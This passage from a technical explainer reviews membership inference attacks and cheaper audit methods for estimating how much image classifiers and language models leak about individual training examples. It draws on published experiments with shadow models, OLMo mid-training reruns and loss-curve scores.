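| Only the ImageNet pictures, with a target trained on CIFAR-10 | Lower TPR at low FPRs, but a much higher AUC |

A real attacker therefore doesn't need any of the target's other training data, as long as the attacker's images come from a similar source. Carlini and colleagues don't explain the higher AUC in the last row.

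The experiment doesn't show how much drawing random halves from one dataset inflates risk estimates. In the first arrangement, each training set is less than a fifth of the collection, so the formula predicts a standard deviation only about 10% too small, compared with 29% for halves. To measure the effect for halves, an auditor would need a collection many times larger than the training set, and would compare each example's AUC across random halves of one small pool with its AUC across fresh samples from the whole collection.

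## Does the method work for large language models, and can something cheaper replace it?

A language model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Each example is a whole text, and its score can be the model's average loss over the tokens. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, trained more than 4,000 such models to test how well LiRA works on them. The models follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and have between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The texts came from C4, a large collection of web pages. In each experiment, they trained every shadow model on a random half of a fixed set of texts, and the largest set held about 100 million texts.

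Most of the attacks used 128 shadow models, or about 64 IN and 64 OUT models per text. Going from 2 models to 16 raised the AUC by 13%, and going from 16 to 128 raised it by 8%, but doubling from 256 to 512 added only 0.2%. The score that worked best for the attack differed from the one for images. Against a model with 140 million parameters, LiRA reached an AUC of 0.678 with losses and 0.576 with logits, the raw outputs that a model converts into probabilities.

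### One pass through the data

Developers often go through their pretraining data only once. A common rule, Chinchilla scaling, sets the amount of data at about 20 tokens per parameter. Under these conditions LiRA beat guessing at every size but never reached an AUC of 0.7:

| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.678 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
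| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

These AUCs are pooled over many texts. For scale, a single text with an AUC of 0.7 and normally distributed scores with equal variance would have a TPR of about 0.9% at an FPR of 0.1%.

Hayes and colleagues have no firm explanation for the odd drop at 489 million parameters. They suggest that small differences between training runs may matter, or that another rule for choosing the amount of data would give steadier results. When they trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, the TPR rose steadily with model size. So larger models leak more from a given dataset, but under Chinchilla scaling they also get more data, which tends to reduce leakage.

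Training for longer on the same texts makes them much easier to detect:

| Model and data | Passes | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 44 million parameters, full dataset | 1 | 0.620 |
| 44 million parameters, half the dataset | 2 | 0.744 |
| 140 million parameters, 7 million texts | 1 | 0.573 |
| Same | 10 | 0.797 |
| 140 million parameters, 500,000 texts | 1 | 0.604 |
| Same | 2 | 0.864 |
| Same | 3 | 0.944 |
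| Same | 13 or more | Close to 1 |

The first two rows involve the same total amount of training. (The 0.573 in the third row is lower than the 0.678 for the same model and amount of data in the previous table, which Hayes and colleagues put down to different learning rates and variation between runs.)

A smaller dataset doesn't always mean more risk, though. In single-pass training of the 140-million-parameter model, the AUC peaked at 0.753 with about a million texts and was below 0.7 for both much smaller and much larger datasets. Presumably one pass over 50,000 texts has too few training steps for the model to learn much from any of them.

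Fine-tuning, which often uses a smaller and more sensitive dataset, is riskier. *What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) tests five attacks on Qwen-3-0.6B fine-tuned on clinical notes. The best attack had an AUC of 0.884 with one training seed but 0.828 and 0.827 with two others, although the members, the settings and the shadow model stayed the same. The ranking of the five attacks didn't change. Resampling the test notes gave a standard deviation of only about 0.002, so an auditor with a single fine-tuned model could think the AUC was accurate to a few thousandths when another seed could change it by more than 0.05.

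### Verdicts that change with the seed

Hayes and colleagues then tested how consistent the attack was on individual texts. They trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same 500,000 or so texts, changing only the seed that sets the order of the training batches, and attacked them all with one set of 128 shadow models. The AUC was stable across copies, at 0.752 with a standard deviation of 0.007, but for many texts the attack's decision about whether the text was in the training data changed from copy to copy.

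If the attack flags a text in a share θ of the copies, two copies picked at random disagree about it with probability

flip rate = 2θ(1 − θ).

The flip rate is 0 for a text that the attack always or never flags, and 0.5 for one that it flags half the time. Hayes and colleagues call a text's verdicts indistinguishable from a coin flip if its θ isn't significantly different from 50%. With 127 copies, a text meets this definition if the attack flags it in 52 to 75 of them. At an FPR of 2%, 18.4% of the members fell in this range. About another 21% were nearly as unstable, with flip rates of at least 0.4, or a θ between about 28% and 72%.

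For members, θ is the per-example TPR, measured here for one exact dataset. A "coin flip" is therefore a text with a TPR of about 50%, which is highly exposed by the standards of pretraining. The attack flags 2% of non-members, whereas a real coin would flag half of them.

The unstable texts could have a higher FPR than the overall 2%, but their average should be at most about 11%. Since the design picks members at random, about 18.4% of the non-members should also be unstable texts. Even if these texts accounted for every false positive, their FPR would average 0.02/0.184, or about 11%. Someone who thought such a text was equally likely to be in or out of the training data could therefore be at least 82% sure that it was in after a "member" verdict.

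Hayes and colleagues are right that one correct verdict doesn't show that a text can be detected reliably. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 15% of the correct "member" verdicts were for coin-flip texts, and 42% were for texts with a flip rate of at least 0.4. A developer who retrained on the same data would often see different texts flagged, much as in the repeated audits of image models.

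They also ran the full rotation on 16.8 million texts, using each of 128 models with 140 million parameters as the target in turn. For each text and each of its IN models, they divided the height of LiRA's IN curve by the sum of the heights of both curves. A value of 0.5 means that the attacker learns nothing from the target's score. The average over all members was 0.543, and a single text's value typically varied by 0.143 between targets, so for most texts the variation was much larger than the signal. But a substantial minority of texts averaged above 0.6.

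Even the attack's highest-scoring guesses were often wrong. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest LiRA scores in one attack on a 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, the TPR was only about 2.5 times the FPR at this threshold, where the evidence should be strongest. By contrast, LiRA's TPR on CIFAR-10 was 84 times its FPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

Even when an attack can detect that a text was in the training data, the model may be very unlikely to repeat it. Hayes and colleagues gave the model the first 50 tokens of each of those 1,000 texts and calculated how likely it was to produce the next 50. The highest probability was 0.67%, and for most of the texts it was below 10⁻⁴³, so in practice the model would never produce them.

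### When the model read the text

Some of the instability comes from the order of training. In the 140-million-parameter model, members used near the end of training were easier to detect, while LiRA gave little evidence either way for most of those used earlier. The seed determines when a text is used, so the same text can be easy to detect in one copy of the model but not in another. The most vulnerable texts also tended to be longer and to contain more unusual words.

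An average over random training orders can therefore misstate a text's risk in the released model. Suppose, hypothetically, that a text has a TPR of 30% when it falls in the last tenth of training and 3% otherwise. Its average TPR is 5.7%, which is too low in the first case and too high in the second. A developer knows the released model's training order and could estimate the TPR from IN models that trained on the text at a similar point. But with 64 IN models, only about six would have trained on it in the last tenth.

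Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, followed this process in OLMo 2 1B, an open model whose data, training recipe and intermediate versions have been published by the Allen Institute for AI. They reran its mid-training stage, which covers 50 billion tokens after 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, and kept the data in its original order. They replaced about 0.2% of the data with 7,814 documents of their own. Each document had a partner of similar source, length and difficulty, and a coin flip decided which of the two went in.

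The rerun is an IN model for all the inserted documents, and the institute's own run is an OUT model for them. This approach requires one training run instead of 128, but it gives only one IN score and one OUT score per document, so it can't measure any single document's TPR.

By comparing the two runs at 24 points during training, Banaei and colleagues could see each document's effect appear and fade. The effect is the rise in the average log-probability per token, compared with the partner's:

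| Document inserted | Effect at its peak | Share left at the end | Effect at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates | 0.084 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After update 20,000 | 0.022 | 82% | 0.018 |

The model forgot most of what it had learned from the early documents. But it had learned much more from them to begin with, because the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, fell steadily to zero. These two effects nearly cancelled out. Banaei and colleagues warn that another learning-rate schedule would change the balance, which may be why recency mattered more in the other experiment.

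### How far a near-perfect comparison gets

An attacker who uses the original run as the reference has almost exactly the comparison that shadow models approximate. On 4,832 pairs of documents that the model had not seen before and that Banaei and colleagues inserted at most once, the AUC was 0.767, but the TPR was only 3.8% at an FPR of 1% and 0.19% at an FPR of 0.1%.

The single threshold for all documents is partly to blame. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv, an archive of scientific papers, and reading it raised the model's probabilities for other arXiv papers too. Papers that the researchers had held out gained 0.042 per token, while inserting a paper added only 0.023 on top of that. A common threshold has to be high enough to avoid these held-out papers, so it misses members from other sources. Separate thresholds for each source, plus a correction for how noisy each document's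 score is, made a large difference:

| Threshold | TPR at 1% FPR | With the noise correction |
|---|---|---|
| One for all documents | 3.8% | 8.8% |
| One for each source | 16.5% | 31.4% |

Even without the correction, the TPR was 52% for posts from StackExchange, a question-and-answer site, compared with 5.5% for full arXiv papers. The pooled results had obscured the fact that StackExchange posts were the most exposed kind of document in the experiment.

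A real attacker doesn't have the original run with just that document missing, but a run with a different seed worked nearly as well as a reference, with an AUC of 0.745. The public version of the model from before mid-training was a much weaker reference, with an AUC of 0.603. Attacks with no reference had AUCs between about 0.5 and 0.57. These attacks apparently measure little besides difficulty, and members and non-members were equally difficult here by design.

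Repetition matters more than any of this. In a smaller set of arXiv papers, the TPR at 1% FPR rose from 6% for one copy to 14% for two, 41% for four and 79% for eight. With only about 100 pairs at each level, one or two held-out papers determined each threshold, so the figures are rough.

Hayes and colleagues found almost no change in AUC (0.683 and 0.680) after removing near-duplicates from C4. But the removal affected only about 4% of the texts, so even a large change in their risk could go unnoticed in the average.

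### What "exposed" can mean for one text

With images, an auditor can reasonably call a photograph exposed if its TPR is high across random halves and seeds. For text in a large pretraining run, the label needs more conditions, above all how many times the model trained on the text and how late in the run. A short post that appears eight times in the data and a long article that appears once pose different problems, even if the same attack flags both.

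A "member" verdict is usually weak evidence that a model trained on a particular text once. At the measured TPR of 3.8% and FPR of 1%, if one candidate in 500 was a member, more than 99% of flagged documents would be non-members.

Training on a collection of documents is easier to detect than training on a single one. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 documents with matched partners are enough to detect training on the group 80% of the time, in a test with a 5% false alarm rate. A publisher with hundreds of articles therefore has a much better chance than a person with one letter. But the publisher still needs comparable articles that the developer certainly didn't use. Otherwise the test may only detect that the model was trained on similar material, and adding more articles doesn't fix that.

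After the researchers used the institute's full post-training recipe to turn the models from both runs into chat assistants, 89% of the average effect remained.

All of these models are small by current standards. An auditor who wanted 128 shadow models of a leading commercial system would have to repeat its pretraining 128 times, which is impractical.

### Reading the risk off the training run

A method that needs less computation has to estimate, from one trained model, how an example would have scored if the developer had left it out. Pollock and colleagues use how the example's loss changes during training. A model learns a plain picture of a ship in the first few passes, and the loss stays low from then on. The loss on an odd picture of a frog stays high for much longer, until the model memorizes it, though both pictures may end up with the same loss.

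Their score, LT-IQR, is the interquartile range of the losses recorded after each pass:

score = (75th percentile of the losses) − (25th percentile of the losses).

Suppose a model makes 100 passes. If the middle half of the ship's losses lies between 0.01 and 0.03, the ship's score is the difference, 0.02. For the frog, a range of 0.1 to 2.0 gives a score of 1.9. The exact formula seems to matter little, since the average loss over the whole run worked about as well.

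Recording the losses added no measurable time to training. In the worst case, it added about 20%, because the developer has to run the unaltered images through the model separately.

To test the score, Pollock and colleagues trained a classifier on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images and attacked it using LiRA with 256 shadow models. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA flagged 2,435 of the training images, and they treated these as the true list of vulnerable images.

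| Images with the highest LT-IQR | Share that LiRA flagged | Share of LiRA's list recovered | Largest share possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 (1%) | 92% | 9% | 10% |
| 750 (3%) | 83% | 26% | 31% |
| 1,250 (5%) | 76% | 39% | 51% |

A random selection would have been right about 10% of the time, and ranking by final loss or by gradient norm (how strongly the example affects the model's weights during training) was right about 20% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the top 1% by LT-IQR was 97% correct, but LiRA flagged 24% of all members there, which made correct selections easier.

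The 92% is impressive for a method that adds almost no computation, but the test is lenient. It counts each of the 250 top images as correct if LiRA flagged it among 2,435 images, even if it isn't one of the 250 most exposed. In the 12 repeated CIFAR-10 audits, the top 1% varied a lot between runs, but most of the images that dropped out stayed near the top. A second full audit would probably also do very well on this test, but much worse if it had to identify the 250 most exposed images.

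LiRA's list also contains only one outcome per image, all from the same target model. LT-IQR may therefore look wrong for ranking an exposed image highly if LiRA missed it by chance, or look right for ranking an image highly if LiRA caught it by chance. Since the loss curve and the outcome come from the same training run, some of the same randomness may affect both. That may suit a developer who cares only about the model being released, but it makes the result weaker evidence about what would happen after retraining.

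Pollock and colleagues acknowledge having no principled way to choose a cut-off for the score. The score ranks images but doesn't give a TPR or an FPR for any of them. It also relies on repeated passes over the training data. In single-pass pretraining, each text produces only one training loss, so a developer would have to run the texts through saved versions of the model to get a loss curve, as in the OLMo experiment.

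### A formula for leaving one example out

In ordinary linear regression, nobody has to retrain a model to learn what would happen without one example. If e is the example's error under the full model and h is its leverage, then

error without the example = e / (1 − h).

Leverage runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly an example pulls the fitted line towards itself, which depends on how unusual its features are. An example with high leverage can be far more exposed than one with a higher loss. Removing an example with an error of 1.5 and a leverage of 0.1 would raise its squared error from 2.25 to 2.78, while removing one with an error of 0.5 and a leverage of 0.8 would raise its squared error from 0.25 to 6.25.

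Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, build on this identity. They fix one example and let the rest of the data vary at random, as it does across shadow models. With n examples and p features, the average rise in squared loss is approximately

2ε²h̄ / (n − p),

where ε is the example's distance from the true line and h̄ is the squared distance of its features from the average, measured relative to their normal spread. An example needs both an unusual position and a surprising value to be at high risk.

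By the same analysis, the gap between the IN and OUT errors, in standard deviations of the OUT errors, is approximately (ε/σ) × √r / (1 + r), where σ is the typical noise in the data and r = h̄/(n − p). The gap is about 0.3 for an ordinary example with ε = σ and r = 0.1, and about 1.4 for an outlier with ε = 3σ and r = 0.5.

Neural networks aren't linear, but the last layer of most of them is. Dorseuil and colleagues therefore treat everything before that layer as fixed and estimate how the loss would change if the developer refitted only the last layer without the example. Their simpler estimate is

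gᵀH⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the example's loss with respect to the last layer's weights, and H is the sum of the second derivatives of all the training losses. The second estimate takes one step of Newton's method, a standard way of finding a minimum, towards the weights that would fit the remaining examples best. Both need one trained model and some matrix algebra.

Dorseuil and colleagues' main ground truth is the per-example vulnerability that LiRA estimates with shadow models. Their scores identified the highest-risk examples better than training loss and gradient norms did, across several datasets and types of network. Those two measures are weak baselines, judging by their results of about 20% in the CIFAR-10 test of loss curves. Dorseuil and colleagues describe their method as a first-pass filter.

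The fixed earlier layers are the most likely weak point. A network that has memorized an odd frog may have changed those layers so that the features they pass to the last layer look ordinary. The frog's leverage and gradient would then both be small, even though a network trained without the frog would misclassify it.

### Learned thresholds and neighbours

Two other approaches borrow information from other examples. The first, quantile regression, trains one extra model to predict a suitable cut-off for each example. The auditor collects non-members and their scores under the target model, and the extra model learns a cut-off t from the content of each one. To aim at an FPR of 0.1%, training minimises the average of this penalty, where s is the non-member's score:

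- 0.999 × (s − t) if s is above t
- 0.001 × (t − s) if s is below t

Setting the cut-off t too low is penalized 999 times as heavily as setting it too high by the same amount, so the average penalty is smallest when 99.9% of the scores of similar non-members lie below t. This gives an unusual frog image a lower cut-off than a typical ship image without requiring any shadow models.

This requires one additional training run and known non-members. An auditor can then measure the pooled TPR on known members to see whether the learned cut-offs beat a common one. To determine how many of the most exposed examples the learned cut-offs recover, the auditor would also need a random-half audit of the same data for comparison.

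The second approach, used in *Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, compares an example's score with those of similar examples. In Mattern and colleagues' version for text, which Hayes and colleagues count among the weaker attacks, the attacker compares the model's loss on a text with its loss on neighbouring texts. If the loss on the original is much lower, the model probably trained on that text. This needs no extra training either, only more queries to the model.

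In the OLMo experiment, thresholds based on documents from the same source quadrupled the TPR when the attacker also had a close reference model. Without one, comparing the model's loss on members with its loss on their matched partners gave an AUC of only 0.519. Those partners were similar in source, length and difficulty but not in wording, so neighbours with more similar wording might do better.

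Both approaches are likely to struggle with the most exposed examples, which are the ones that matter most. An example is often exposed because nothing else in the data resembles it, which leaves no good neighbours to compare it with and few similar non-members to learn a cut-off from. If it does have a close lookalike, that lookalike may also be a member, and the model will then have a low loss on both.

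### Why a good figure for the model doesn't name the examples

A developer who only wants to know how much a model leaks overall can often find out without shadow models. They can hold back some data and compare the model's losses on it with its losses on the training data. This gives an AUC, but only for the loss attack. Pollock and colleagues also suggest that the distribution of LT-IQR scores might serve as an estimate of a whole model's leakage, since the distribution changes shape as the model memorizes more.

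None of these figures depends on which member has which score. If the attack scores were shuffled among the members, so that the frog got the ship's score, for example, the set of member scores would stay the same, and so would the AUC and the pooled TPR at every threshold. But a list of the most exposed images would now be random.

This also happens with real attacks. Pollock and colleagues compared several of them on the same CIFAR-10 model, this time counting an image as vulnerable if any of three attacks flagged it: LiRA, Ye and colleagues' attack, or RMIA. RMIA compares an example both with shadow models and with other examples.

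| Method | Shadow models | AUC | TPR at 0.1% FPR | Vulnerable images in its top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 256 | 0.74 | 9.7% | 100% |
| LiRA | 16 | 0.69 | 4.6% | 99% |
| RMIA | 2 | 0.65 | 2.6% | 96% |
| Ye and colleagues | 8 | 0.65 | 0% | 74% |
| Loss attack | None | 0.61 | 0% | 11% |
| LT-IQR | None | – | – | 93% |

(The 100% in the first row is true by definition, because the images that LiRA flags count as vulnerable.)

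The loss attack's AUC is only slightly below RMIA's, yet the 1% of images it ranks highest include hardly more vulnerable ones than a random selection would, because the images with the lowest losses are mostly easy ones. By contrast, three-quarters of the images ranked highest by the attack of Ye and colleagues are vulnerable, even though its TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is zero, which makes the model look safe. The TPR is zero because the attack can't reach that FPR with eight shadow models.

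Developers who can train a model a few times have a useful option between LT-IQR, which needs no extra models, and a full audit, which needs hundreds. Two shadow models were slightly better than LT-IQR at finding vulnerable images, and 16 were nearly perfect by this lenient standard. An auditor could use either number of models to list candidates, and train hundreds only to measure how exposed those candidates are.
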